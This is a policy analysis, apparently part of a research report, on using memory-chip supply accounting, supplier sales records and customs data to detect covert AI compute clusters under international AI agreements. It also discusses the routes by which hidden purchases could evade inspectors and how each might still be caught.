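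An inspector could use even a large residual if it were known precisely, by subtracting the legitimate users and seeing what was left. In 5% of runs the residual fell below zero, which is impossible, and this gives a rough idea of the error. If the errors follow a bell curve, the estimated residual is 1.64 standard deviations above zero, so one standard deviation is about $2.1 billion, or 6% of the market. That is nearly 18 times the value of the cluster's memory.

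The true error is probably larger, because Epoch AI lists the price of HBM among the inputs it varies, but not the size of the HBM market. Micron put the 2025 market at $35 billion and Goldman Sachs at $36 billion, a difference that would pay for the HBM in more than 800,000 H100s. TrendForce's estimates of the four designers' shares add up to 95%, compared with Epoch AI's 90%, and that difference would pay for the HBM in about 1.5 million H100s.

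If an inspector accepts a false alarm in 5% of years and wants a 95% chance of detecting a hidden purchase, the alarm must be set 1.64 standard deviations above the expected residual in the balance. The missing memory must then equal twice that, or about 3.3 standard deviations.

| Hidden cluster | Value of its HBM | Share of 2025 market | Largest standard deviation that would work |
|---|---|---|---|
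| 10,000 H100s | $12 million | 0.03% | 0.01% of the market |
| 100,000 H100s | $120 million | 0.34% | 0.1% |
| 1 million H100s | $1.2 billion | 3.4% | 1% |
| 5.8 million H100s | $7 billion | 20% | 6% (roughly today's) |

Detecting 100,000 H100s would require estimates nearly 60 times as precise as current ones. Better analysis of public data seems unlikely to achieve this. Detecting a million H100s would require estimates about six times as precise, which might be feasible with exact figures from suppliers.

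Inspectors can reduce some errors by adding up the balances for several years. If Nvidia has a large stock of unsold chips in December and sells them in March, the error in one year's balance cancels out in the next. A secret purchase doesn't cancel out, so the total will include all of it. But an error that repeats every year, such as a price estimate that is always too low, also accumulates.

### Where the errors come from

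Analysts publish market shares as rounded percentages, which causes errors in the estimate. In the Micron example, a share of 21% could mean anything from 20.5% to 21.5%, so the estimated quarterly market would be between $9.3 billion and $9.8 billion. The difference caused by rounding alone would equal the value of the HBM in almost 400,000 H100s.

The assumed price matters even more. At $15 per gigabyte, the four designers' $31.5 billion of HBM in 2025 was about 2.1 billion GB. If the average price was $16, the same number of gigabytes cost $2.1 billion more, which would shrink the residual from $3.5 billion to $1.4 billion. Actual prices vary with volume and contract length. If TrendForce's forecast for HBM4, equivalent to $24 to $44 per gigabyte, is right, the problem will be worse in 2027, because an analyst who chose the wrong end of that range would be off by nearly a factor of two.

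An inspector could avoid the price problem by counting bits instead of dollars. Epoch AI uses dollars because the published estimates of the total market are in dollars. Published volumes are scarce and can be unreliable. In *SK Hynix, Samsung see exports of multi-chip packages fall in January 2025*, Chiang and Strom report an industry estimate that Samsung supplied just over 2 billion GB of HBM in the fourth quarter of 2024. Even at $12 per gigabyte, this would have cost $24 billion, more than three times the whole market, so the figure must be in gigabits. An inspector who read it as gigabytes would overstate Samsung's output by a factor of eight.

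Chip numbers are uncertain because companies report revenue for groups of products. Nvidia's accounts don't separate the H100 from the H200, which has 141 GB of HBM instead of 80. Epoch AI estimates the mix by fitting a curve to six pieces of public information, including export rules, press reports and comments by Nvidia's chief executive. If Nvidia sold a million of these chips and the estimated share of H200s was 10 percentage points too low, the calculation would omit about 6 million GB of HBM, three-quarters of what 100,000 H100s need.

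Inventory may be the most misleading item, because it can consist of exactly the hardware an inspector is looking for. Reuters reported that Nvidia had around 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025, most likely intended for Chinese customers once the United States allowed their export. Their HBM was worth about $1.5 billion, over 4% of that year's market. An inspector who knew only the sales figures would have found enough HBM missing for 1.2 million H100s, although it was in Nvidia's unsold stock.

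Nvidia's stock of raw materials presents a similar difficulty. It was worth $3.8 billion in January 2026, but the company does not disclose how much of that was HBM. Epoch AI assumes that about three-quarters of the stock was for GPUs and that HBM made up 30% to 70% of that portion. On those assumptions, the HBM was worth between $0.9 billion and $2 billion, and the difference corresponds to 950,000 H100s. Epoch AI doesn't model inventory for Google and Amazon, whose manufacturing partners hold the parts, and expects its estimates to understate their HBM use.

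The timing of production also matters because the market is growing quickly. When Epoch AI moved its one-year window back by eight weeks to match the time of packaging, total supply fell from $35 billion to $31.6 billion, an average of more than $400 million for each week.

Some of the residual belongs to legitimate users outside the four companies. Meta, Microsoft, Huawei and the Chinese chip designer Cambricon all develop AI chips that Epoch AI does not track. Before the US restrictions, China received about 20% of Samsung's HBM exports, according to The Asia Business Daily's *US Imposes Export Controls on HBM from China*. Under an agreement, these companies could declare their chips and the inspector could subtract them, but the other errors would remain.

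### The Chinese stockpile in the 2024 figures

The HBM that Chinese companies stockpiled in 2024 offers a partial test of the method. In the fourth quarter, the residual, meaning HBM that did not go to the four designers, was $2.65 billion. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung shipped around 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese companies in December. If these were mostly 16 GB stacks at $12 to $15 per gigabyte, they were worth $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion, between half and two-thirds of the residual. They would have been enough for 1.75 million of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips, which use four stacks each. After the US restrictions took effect, the residual fell to $940 million.

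Epoch AI considers this a sign that the residual contains real information, which seems right for purchases of this size. But an inspector watching at the time might not have noticed much. The four designers had used only 64–68% of HBM throughout 2024, so a residual of 36% was not unusual. It grew in dollars mostly because the whole market grew by half that quarter. The clearest change was the drop in early 2025, after the stockpiling had ended. Epoch AI also already knew about the Chinese purchases when it interpreted the figures, which it published nearly a year and a half later, in May 2026. The December shipments leave about $1 billion or more of the residual unexplained, enough to buy the HBM for some 800,000 H100s.

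A second balance, of packaging capacity, can help show what happened to the missing memory. Nearly all advanced AI chips go through CoWoS, a process that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC uses to join processors and HBM. In the fourth quarter of 2024, the four designers used 98% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity but only 64% of the world's HBM. That left almost no capacity at TSMC for anyone else to turn the remaining HBM into AI chips, so most of it probably went into storage or to packaging plants elsewhere. By late 2025, the designers used 97% of HBM and 84% of CoWoS capacity, so a secret chipmaker would have had more trouble finding memory than packaging.

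### Counting finished chips instead

An inspector can also compare the total number of finished AI chips with the number traced to known owners. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips worldwide to the companies that own them, leaving 4.5 million, or 22%. Of these, 1.12 million are in the Chinese total and 3.36 million belong to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

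The HBM balance currently leaves 10% unaccounted for, compared with 22% for the chip balance. But the two would reveal different violations. Suppose a front company buys 100,000 H100s for a secret project. The HBM residual stays the same, because Nvidia made the chips and Epoch AI counts their memory as Nvidia's. In the chip balance, 100,000 more chips have no known owner, unless the front company looks legitimate enough for analysts to count it as a known owner. Now suppose a state secretly buys HBM and makes its own chips. The HBM residual rises by $120 million, but the chips never enter the chip balance because analysts don't know they exist.

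The first case is more urgent for most countries, since very few can make advanced AI chips but many can buy them. The chip balance also has more room for improvement. If designers gave inspectors the serial number and buyer of every chip, counting could replace most of the estimates from revenue. The 4.5 million untraced chips result mainly from relying on public information.

Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house about 15% of the world's AI chips, or 3 million, although it looked only for large data centres. An owner with many declared sites could move some chips to an undeclared one without changing either balance. To detect this, inspectors would have to visit the data centres and compare the chips there with the owner's list.

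### Do customs figures separate HBM from other memory?

SK hynix and Samsung make over 80% of the world's HBM, but South Korean export statistics combine HBM with other products, which limits their use as a check on supply estimates. HBM falls in a category for packages that contain several chips, which also includes phone memory that combines DRAM and flash. This category made up a quarter of the country's chip exports by value, according to 김 (2026), in *수출 하방 받치는 HBM 등 복합구조칩·SSD…11개월째 세자릿수↑*. Total chip exports were $56.4 billion in October 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's chip export boom increasingly reliant on US-led supply chain* (2026). If the share was the same that month, the category was worth about $14 billion. At 2025 prices, the HBM for 100,000 H100s would be less than 1% of that.

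Analysts narrow the figures down by factory city and by shipments to Taiwan. Using data from Aicel, a South Korean firm, Chiang and Strom report that exports of these packages from SK hynix's two main production sites fell by 30% in January 2025, to $1.29 billion. Exports from Samsung's sites fell by 62%. Samsung's larger decline fits the end of the Chinese stockpiling, and the company expected lower HBM sales because of export restrictions. But it also blamed customers waiting for improved products, and some analysts saw a seasonal dip. South Korea's exports to Taiwan in this category fell by 51%, or about $1 billion, in the same month. If ordinary business can cause a change this large, a $120 million purchase will not stand out.

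The destination in the customs data is often just the next factory, so an inspector who took it literally would place much of the memory sold to American customers in Asia. Korean HBM usually goes to Taiwan for packaging at TSMC (Wang, 2026, *South Korean chip exports increasingly flow to Taiwan for TSMC packaging*). Over the past year, Taiwan received 50% of the memory exports from SK hynix's sites at Icheon and Cheongju, and China and Hong Kong received 41%. Yet customers in the United States provided 69% of the company's revenue in 2025, according to a Bank of Korea report covered in *Korea's chip exposure to US tech giants deepens* (Im, 2026).

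Shipping routes can also change quickly. In August 2026, DIGITIMES, citing SemiAnalysis, reported that HBM shipments were moving sharply from Taiwan to Malaysia. The obvious explanation for a new destination is that a chip company has started using a packaging plant there, but the change would still be worth investigating.

Comparing South Korea's export figures with Taiwan's import figures could help find shipments that left for Taiwan and never arrived. Nuclear inspectors make a similar comparison, and the IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* has an entry for the "shipper/receiver difference". However, all memory chips share one six-digit international customs code, which countries may subdivide differently. Micron's factories in Taiwan can also supply TSMC without any memory crossing a border. Once HBM is inside an AI chip or a server, customs statistics no longer count it as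 memory. Customs data might therefore help confirm total supply or explain a large shift such as the one in early 2025, but they can't show whether all the memory is accounted for.

### Why the method is weaker for conventional DRAM

HBM is the easiest type of memory to match to known AI chips because almost all of it goes into AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) contrasts it with advanced processor wafers, which are also used for phones, PCs and network equipment. The four designers used only about 11% of those wafers. Matching the wafers to known AI chips would leave the other 89% to explain, and most of that would be in products like phones.

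Conventional DRAM has the same problem on a larger scale. To find a secret project, an inspector would first have to account for the memory in every kind of electronic device. Small errors in the estimated average memory per device would be enough to hide a cluster. If PC makers ship 65 million machines in a quarter and the inspector's estimate is off by 1 GB per machine, the total error is 65 PB, more than twice the roughly 25 PB of DDR5 needed in the servers for 100,000 H100s.

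The amount of DDR5 in an AI server also varies. Nvidia fixes the amount of HBM in an H100, but the buyer of a server chooses how many memory modules to install and can add or remove them at any time. If the owners of a million declared H100s had put 1.5 terabytes in each eight-chip server instead of the 2 terabytes an inspector assumed, the inspector would overstate their use by about 63 PB. A secret project could take that much memory, enough for the servers of 250,000 H100s, without leaving a gap in the inspector's accounts.

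Stocks of conventional memory are also harder to check than stocks of HBM. A few memory makers, chip designers and packaging companies hold nearly all the HBM that is not yet in a finished chip. Thousands of distributors, computer makers and repair shops hold conventional modules, and people can reuse modules from old servers. An inspector could account for all of the factories' output for a year and still miss a cluster built with second-hand memory.

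## What would suppliers' customer records show that market data cannot?

Memory makers' records would show who placed an unusual order, which price and output figures cannot. A company with no known data centres could buy the memory for 5,000 AI servers and raise the average price by only about 0.2%, but its order would stand out in a combined list of the suppliers' customers. The shortage has made these records more complete, because suppliers now sell much of their output under five-year agreements and ask buyers who the end customer is. The main proposals for verifying AI agreements would require suppliers to account for HBM, but not for ordinary server memory sold between member countries. A reporting system could cover those sales, but it would not track memory that distributors resell or include producers outside the agreement.

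### What a memory maker knows

A memory maker's records list the product, quantity, price and delivery address of each order. The supplier often also has large customers' forecasts of their needs in later quarters, because a factory takes months to turn a blank wafer into finished memory. If it asks for a deposit, it knows which company paid. Big buyers usually test a module in their own machines before ordering in volume, so the supplier's engineers may also know the server model.

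Suppliers' customer records identify the direct buyer, which prices don't, even when that buyer is a distributor or server assembler and the supplier doesn't know the end user. When North American cloud companies took over Chinese companies' orders in late 2026, the price barely changed, but the suppliers' records would identify both groups.

The records also reveal purchases earlier than market data does. Manufacturers had finished much of their negotiation over 2027 capacity by August 2026, as Han reported in *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* (2026). An inspector with access to those negotiations could ask about a strange customer several months before the first delivery.

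### How the shortage added to these records

Many customers that used to buy short-term have signed long-term agreements, so suppliers now know their plans years ahead. The two South Korean makers have committed about 70% of their capacity to such agreements and Micron about 60%, according to supply-chain sources cited in *Memory LTAs lock up 50-70% of capacity* (Han, 2026). Suppliers have also been extending the agreements from three years to five.

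The three makers use different contract terms, which 박 compares in *삼성·SK·마이크론의 '메모리 5년 계약' 시대의 다른 셈 법* (2026). Samsung extends its agreements each year, so a contract that now ends in 2030 will end in 2031 after next year's extension. Customers commit to volumes, while the parties usually renegotiate prices every year or half-year. SK hynix adapts prices, deposits and contract structure to each customer. Micron's contracts are the strictest, with "take-or-pay" clauses that make customers pay even if they refuse the memory.

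By the end of July 2026, Micron had signed 16 agreements, 14 of which had a combined minimum value of about $100 billion. Customers had backed the agreements with $22 billion in prepayments and other financial commitments, including $18 billion in cash. *Samsung advances jump 70% amid shift to long-term memory deals* (Wang, 2026) reports that Samsung's total advances from customers rose by 70.4% in the first half of the year. Unlike OpenAI's letters of intent, these agreements put customers' money at risk.

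Few companies are involved. Samsung had signed with five data-centre companies and was close to signing with five AI companies. SK hynix had concluded talks with a little over ten customers. With Micron's 16, that makes roughly 30 completed agreements, which a small team of inspectors could read in full. Outsiders know much less, since Samsung did not name its ten customers and 박 could only report the industry's guesses about who they were.

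A secret project without a long-term agreement would have to buy from the remaining 30–40% of capacity, so an inspector could concentrate on those sales. This would not help if the project belonged to a large cloud company that already had an agreement, because the supplier's records would show a known customer buying a plausible amount.

In January 2026, Nikkei Asia reported that Samsung, SK hynix and Micron were asking buyers to disclose their end customers and order volumes, according to TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix and Micron Reportedly Rein In Orders to Curb Hoarding* (2026). One buyer said the companies had become stricter and wanted to know whether the demand was real, according to EMSNow's *Big three memory chip manufacturers policing customers to prevent hoarding*.

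The suppliers had a commercial reason to ask, since shortages encourage customers to inflate their orders. Jones (2025), head of sales at the memory supplier Intelligent Memory, complains about the practice in *Guys, can we please stop inflating orders?* Tom's Hardware (2026) connects the new checks to the slump of 2022.

These checks would not stop a secret AI project, because a supplier that only wants to avoid hoarders would be satisfied with a customer who plans to install every module. The reports also describe suppliers asking questions, but don't mention them seeking proof by visiting a data centre or requesting a server's serial number. The answers could still be valuable to an inspector, who can check a buyer's claim by asking the named end customer whether it ordered the memory.

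Sales to module makers and traders are harder to follow, but their share has probably fallen as suppliers commit more output to long-term agreements.

Much of this information could disappear when the shortage ends, because a supplier with full warehouses has little reason to ask customers awkward questions. The five-year agreements will last longer, but in a weak market, an inspector who wanted the names of end customers would need a rule requiring suppliers to collect them.

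### An order that a price would not reveal

Suppose a logistics company that rents all its computing from cloud providers suddenly orders 160,000 server memory modules of 64 GB each. The order would cost about $155 million at late-2026 prices and would be enough for 5,000 servers with 32 modules each. If each server held eight H100s, the cluster would have 40,000 H100s.

The order would take about 10 PB of memory, or 0.1% of a quarter's output. With a combined elasticity of 0.5, it would raise the price of a $970 module by 0.2%, to about $972, and nobody could distinguish that increase from ordinary variation.

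The same order would be hard to miss in the supplier's records. If the company had bought 3,000 modules the year before, it would now be buying more than 50 times as many. The records might also show delivery to a site that no one had declared as a data centre, or a deposit paid by another company.

The order could still have an innocent explanation. The company might be starting a cloud business, speculating on higher prices, or buying on behalf of a declared data centre. An inspector can check each of these. Modules held for speculation should be in a warehouse and can be counted, and a declared data centre should have a matching purchase in its own books. With only a price anomaly, the inspector wouldn't know which company to ask.

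A single supplier might not notice the purchase if the company split the order. If the company bought a third each from Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, each supplier would sell it about 53,000 modules for $52 million. That is less than 0.1% of Samsung's quarterly DRAM revenue of roughly $73 billion. Someone would have to combine the three suppliers' records to see the whole purchase. Combining them would also expose the duplicate orders that exaggerate demand in a shortage.

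### What verification proposals ask for

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, come closest to covering ordinary memory. They propose financial intelligence on purchases of "AI-relevant raw materials, chips, and other data center components", since a covert AI project is expensive and might leave a money trail. They rate its feasibility as high and think it could be ready within a year. Their wording would cover server memory as a data-centre component, but they don't mention it. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include financial intelligence.

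Scher and Thiergart also suggest a registry of key production facilities and chain-of-custody records, in which firms document each time a component is transferred or stored along the AI chip supply chain. Inspectors would visit chip factories and audit their inventories. These measures clearly suit HBM, but they would apply to DDR5 only if the agreement counted server modules as part of the AI chip supply chain.

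*Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives suppliers' information a smaller role. It proposes six main layers of verification, such as security features in AI chips and protection for whistleblowers, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself. It lists documents that data-centre suppliers disclose privately as a less robust supplement to these layers, along with satellite images and news reports.

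The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has the most exact provisions. Article VI requires monitoring of the "production, sale, transfer, and installation" of new AI chips, and lists HBM fabrication among the activities to monitor. A facility that inspectors can't monitor must stop making AI chips. Article V requires each country to register its AI chip clusters within 120 days, update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips.

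Ordinary DRAM falls under a different rule. The treaty defines "advanced computer chips" as those made with a process at least as advanced as 28 nanometres, a measure of how fine the circuits are. Modern DRAM seems to qualify, although the draft doesn't mention DRAM. Member countries could sell such chips to non-members only with authorisation and tracking, but Article VI explicitly leaves sales within and between member countries unrestricted. The logistics company's order would therefore go unreported if the company and its suppliers were all in member countries.

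Under an appendix to the treaty, authorities would also collect the previous few years' sales records from AI chip makers, distributors and server manufacturers such as Dell and Supermicro. International inspectors could check samples instead of reading every record. Memory makers are not on the list, although a server manufacturer's records might include the memory it installed.

| Proposal | Information required | Does it cover ordinary server memory? |
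|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Purchases of data-centre components | Yes in principle, but not by name |
| Scher and Thiergart | Custody records for AI chip components | Only if the agreement defines it as a component |
| *Verifying International Agreements on AI* | Data-centre suppliers' private documents | Possibly, as supplementary evidence |
| Scher and colleagues, Article VI | HBM fabrication; AI chip production and sales | No |
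| Scher and colleagues, Article VI | Exports of advanced non-AI chips to outsiders | Apparently, but only when it leaves the member countries |

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that governments also search customs records for unexplained movements of critical hardware. Such searches could catch some memory shipments, but not a domestic supplier's sale to a domestic buyer.

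Suppliers' records of who bought ordinary server memory become useful when chip tracking fails. Someone who has obtained AI chips secretly still needs server memory, and may have to buy it separately from a supplier who knows nothing about the chips. If inspectors can follow every AI chip from the factory to a monitored building, they don't need these records.

### How reporting could work

Suppliers could send an inspectorate a report every 90 days, on the same schedule as the draft treaty's chip register. For each sale, the report would list the customer, part number, quantity, delivery site and, where known, end user. The inspectorate would not need prices. Forecasts and orders for the coming year would go in a separate part, since customers can change or cancel them.

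Any exemption for small sales would encourage buyers to split their orders. If orders under 1,000 modules were exempt, a buyer could equip 31 AI servers, enough for about 250 H100s, with each unreported order. Suppliers already keep sales records electronically, so it would be simpler for them to report every sale and for the inspectorate to decide which ones to examine.

The inspectorate would then combine the returns, link names that belong to the same owner, and compare each customer's purchases with its past orders and declared data centres. It would ask about any mismatches. Large buyers could also report their purchases. If Micron reported selling 100,000 modules to a cloud company that reported receiving 80,000, at least one return would be wrong.

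An auditor would also have to check that the suppliers had reported everything. This could be done with a material balance that uses the supplier's own figures instead of public estimates. Suppose a supplier's factories test and approve 2,000 PB of memory in a quarter, roughly Micron's share of world output. If its stocks rise by 50 PB and it reports selling 1,930 PB, then 20 PB is missing, which would be enough for the servers of 80,000 H100s.

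The auditor should start from the number of chips that passed the final test, not from wafers. Calculating memory from wafers would require an estimate of the share of chips that work. If the true share is 90%, an error of one percentage point in that estimate changes the total by about 22 PB, more than the amount missing in the example. Test machines record each chip, so their logs should be much more accurate, provided that inspectors can prevent the supplier from altering them.

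### Trade secrets

Memory makers guard their customer records closely. Samsung would not comment on pricing or customer relationships when Reuters asked about the shortage in December 2025, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). A customer's orders can reveal how many products it expects to sell and when it will launch a new product. If suppliers learned that a customer's inventory was low, they could demand higher prices.

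An inspectorate can reduce the risk by collecting less and releasing almost nothing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes computer clusters, secured by both sides, that can take in a large amount of confidential data but release only a short answer. The memory returns could go into such a cluster, which would send inspectors only the names of customers whose purchases did not match their declarations. The paper also describes information about who owns AI hardware as less sensitive than how they use it, because competitors can't build a better model from ownership information.

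Publishing totals would be risky even without customers' names. If two suppliers sell HBM to the same chip designer and the inspectorate publishes the designer's total purchases, each supplier could subtract its own sales and learn how much its rival sold.

The IAEA's standard nuclear inspection agreements require it to protect commercial and industrial secrets, which is an encouraging precedent for keeping customer records confidential. But the memory market has so few suppliers and so few large customers that a leak could do unusual damage. Suppliers would probably accept reporting only if the law required all of them to do it.

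### The risk of helping a cartel

Competition authorities have particular reason to worry about a shared database in the DRAM industry, because from 1998 to 2002 the main manufacturers coordinated the prices they charged large computer makers. In the United States, Samsung paid a fine of $300 million, Hynix $185 million and Infineon $160 million, and several executives went to prison. Micron avoided a fine by cooperating with the investigation. In 2010, the European Commission imposed fines totalling €331 million after finding that the manufacturers had exchanged secret information, mostly in one-to-one contacts, to coordinate their prices.

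A list of every supplier's sales could make such a cartel more stable. Each member can gain by secretly selling more than its share, and the others find it hard to tell whether a rival is cheating or demand has fallen. With shared sales figures, they would know within weeks.

Because the cartel worked through contacts between competitors, suppliers should not see each other's data, but they could still send their own to an inspectorate. If each company reports separately to an independent body and gets nothing back, it learns nothing new about its rivals. Industry associations and market research firms would be poor choices to run the system, because they depend on the companies for membership fees or sales. Governments would also have to require reporting by law, so that a supplier that complied could not be sued for taking part in an agreement among competitors.

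Governments would then have to decide whether competition authorities could use the returns. Factory records could help settle whether suppliers had held back production in 2025 and 2026. But a supplier that expected its returns to be used in a price-fixing case would have more reason to falsify them. An inspectorate set up mainly to find hidden AI clusters would probably get better data if the law kept the two uses separate.

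### Suppliers who protect their own government

A memory maker might help its government hide a project. The United States could order Micron to leave a sale out of its returns, and China could order CXMT to do the same. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* assumes that a determined state could make hardware designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users all collude against the inspectors.

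Audits would make hiding a sale more complicated. If Micron omitted a sale of 10 PB, its reported sales would fall short of its tested output by about 0.5%. To hide the gap, it could falsify the test logs or assign the memory to another customer. That customer would have to falsify its purchase records to match. More people would know about the deception at each step, and one of them might report it.

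A government would also find it harder to get help from foreign suppliers. Samsung would take a serious risk by lying to inspectors to hide a secret American or Chinese project, and would gain little beyond the sale. Inspectors should therefore audit Micron most closely when they suspect the United States, and CXMT when they suspect China. CXMT would be harder to audit because it earns nearly all its revenue in China, so few of its customers' records would be outside the Chinese government's control.

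Even a careful audit can't exclude collusion. If an inspector finds only that a supplier's records agree with each other, they should treat that as weaker evidence than agreement between records in two rival countries.

### Cost

Reporting would probably cost the memory makers little, since they already record their sales, and cost more for distributors and small computer makers, which would have to document their own customers. Auditors would need access to factories in several countries. A 0.01% levy on DRAM revenue at its late-2026 level would raise about $77 million a year, enough to pay for about 300 employees at $250,000 each.

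The levy would raise less in a slump, when revenue falls but the number of modules to track does not. A fixed fee for each petabyte sold would give the inspectorate a steadier income.

### Where the records stop

The supplier's record usually shows only the first buyer. If a distributor buys 10,000 modules and sells them in lots of 100, the memory maker may not know any of the final customers. Distributors could report their sales as well, but their customers can resell the memory, and second-hand modules would not appear in any manufacturer's current sales.

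The first buyer of HBM is often a chip designer such as Nvidia, so an inspector would have to check Nvidia's records next, and then the server maker's.

Quarterly returns would cover only new sales, so they would also miss memory bought before the agreement. Suppliers could hand over records from earlier years, as the draft treaty asks AI chip makers to do. But those records would often lack the names of end users, which suppliers reportedly began asking for more strictly only in early 2026.

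A producer outside the agreement could supply an entire project without filing a return. An agreement that included South Korea and the United States but not China would cover most of the world's memory, but a secret project in China could still buy all its server modules from CXMT. CXMT had about 9% of the market in the third quarter of 2026. If its share of output was similar, it made about 900 PB that quarter, enough for the servers of 3.6 million H100s.

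## How could a state or company hide its memory purchases?

A secret buyer could keep its purchases from showing up in price data by buying slowly. To avoid attention in suppliers' records, it could split its orders among front companies, buy through a declared cloud business, reuse old servers or turn to a memory maker outside the agreement. Each method adds delay, raises costs or reduces performance, and most leave evidence outside the memory maker's records. The closest real test is the smuggling of AI chips to China, which Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates at 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The public evidence of that smuggling comes from indictments, trade and ownership records, on-site counts and black-market offers, and none of it comes from memory prices or output figures.

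### Buying slowly

A project that spread its purchase of memory for 100,000 H100s evenly over two years would raise prices by only about 0.1%.

The main drawback of buying slowly is delay. A project that switches on its servers as they arrive averages half its planned computing power over those two years. If it waits until the cluster is complete, its first chips are two years old when it starts. Slow buyers also risk price changes. The 25 PB of DDR5 in such a cluster would have cost $40–60 million at average DRAM prices before the surge, and about $380 million in the third quarter of 2026.

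Buying slowly still leaves every order on suppliers' books, so an inspector who adds up two years of orders will find the full amount. It also gives people more time to talk. If the chance of a leak were 5% in each quarter, the chance of at least one leak over eight quarters would be 34%.

### Splitting orders among front companies

A buyer could split its purchase among front companies so that each order looks ordinary. The servers for 100,000 H100s need about 400,000 memory modules of 64 GB. If fifty companies shared the purchase, each would buy 8,000 modules, enough for 250 servers, for about $7.8 million. A small cloud provider might plausibly place an order of that size.

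Chip smugglers have good reason to keep orders small, because a large order can draw an inspection. One Chinese vendor told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time. According to a press report that Epoch AI quotes, a broker who called himself William arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company, and Nvidia sent staff to check the installation because the order was so large.

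Each front company needs a bank account, a delivery address and someone who can answer a supplier's questions. In a shortage, it may also have trouble getting any memory, because suppliers serve their established customers first. If the front companies all bought on the spot market at once, they could push up spot prices, so the project would also have to buy slowly.

Splitting an order among several companies also leaves evidence in more places. The companies may share owners or a source of money, and their modules must eventually reach the same cluster. An investigator who exposes one company can follow its payments and deliveries to the others.

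### Buying inside a declared cloud business

A cloud company with a million declared H100s could obtain the server memory for another 40,000 by ordering 4% more than the declared chips required. The supplier might assume that the extra modules were spares. The hidden project would get good prices and reliable deliveries, which front companies would struggle to match.

The company would risk its legitimate business, though, and some of its purchasing and data-centre staff would have to know or be deceived. It would also have to explain why its sites contained fewer modules than it had bought. It could claim the missing modules had failed, but an inspector could ask to see the broken ones or check how many the company had returned under warranty.

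Sometimes a company can buy through a foreign subsidiary without deceiving anyone. fnnews (2026), a South Korean news site, reports that Chinese AI companies bought restricted American chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. They could do so because in May 2025 the Trump administration had stopped enforcing a rule on worldwide chip sales. An AI agreement that covered companies based on their location, regardless of who owned them, would have the same loophole.

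### Reusing old servers

A project that moves old servers to a secret site buys no new memory, so it doesn't affect current prices, orders or factory output. The A100, Nvidia's main AI chip before the H100, is an obvious candidate for reuse. Epoch AI counts one A100 as slightly less than a third of an H100, so a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about 315,000 A100s in nearly 40,000 servers. These chips would use almost twice as much electricity as 100,000 H100s.

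Taking only the memory is less useful because HBM is normally bonded into the AI chip's package, and DDR4 modules from older servers don't fit the DDR5 slots of an H100 server.

A purchase of used servers is most likely to show up in the previous owner's records. A cloud company that retires 40,000 servers should be able to show who bought or scrapped them. If it still needs the computing power, it will also have to order replacements, which would appear in suppliers' books but look like a normal upgrade.

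### Buying from a domestic producer

China's CXMT could supply a secret Chinese project without creating any foreign sales records. It has plenty of conventional DRAM, and its revenue reached $7.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, more than eight times as much as a year earlier, according to The Wire China. Its supply of HBM is more limited. In February 2026, AI Frontiers wrote that CXMT was making second-generation HBM, which Korean companies introduced in 2016, and developing the third generation, but was still three to four years behind its rivals. The article forecast, with great uncertainty, that Chinese makers would produce about 7 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for about 600,000 chips comparable to the H100. (It calls the stacks dies, but its arithmetic treats them as stacks.) A secret project would have to take its share from Huawei and other Chinese chip designers, which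 already lack good HBM. If it took a large amount of CXMT's DDR5 instead, Chinese PC and server makers would need more from Korean suppliers, who would notice the extra orders but might not know the reason for them.

### How Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling

The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Smugglers therefore have to buy conspicuous, expensive hardware from a few companies under false pretences, much as a secret AI project would.

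Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. For the first, it collected allegations of diversion from indictments and investigative journalism. These allegations cover about 157,000 chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100s, and the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for almost 90% of that computing power. Epoch then lowered this figure to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, and raised it to account for undiscovered cases.

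A simplified calculation shows that the estimate of smuggled chips depends most on the share of smuggling that investigators detect. If three-quarters of the alleged Supermicro chips reached China, along with half of the chips missing at Megaspeed and all of those in the smaller cases, the total is about 190,000 H100-equivalents. If 80% of the allegations are accurate, about 150,000 remain. If investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling, the true total is about 610,000, somewhat above Epoch AI's median of 530,000. At a detection rate of 10% it would be 1.5 million, and at 80% it would be 190,000.

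For the second estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the number of black-market vendors in China by the number of chips each one sells in a year, using ranges based mostly on press reports. For example, 80 vendors selling an average of 1,500 chips each would sell 120,000 a year. Epoch AI assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such vendors, so the total in this example would be about 146,000.

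| Estimate | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| From diversion cases | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| From the resale market | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The combined figure would be about a third of China's AI computing power. It fits earlier estimates, including one by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024. This is weak confirmation, because Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale method from that study.

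Nobody has measured the detection rate. Epoch AI assumes a range of 10–80% with a median of about 25%, though a footnote gives the upper end as 60%. It based these values partly on detection rates for tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (about 33%). It also argues that detection is easier than interception, because catching a repeat offender can reveal years of earlier deals. The 25% figure isn't a good estimate of the chance of finding a secret cluster, because selling restricted chips is legal within China and vendors there advertise and talk to reporters, which a secret project would have no reason to do.

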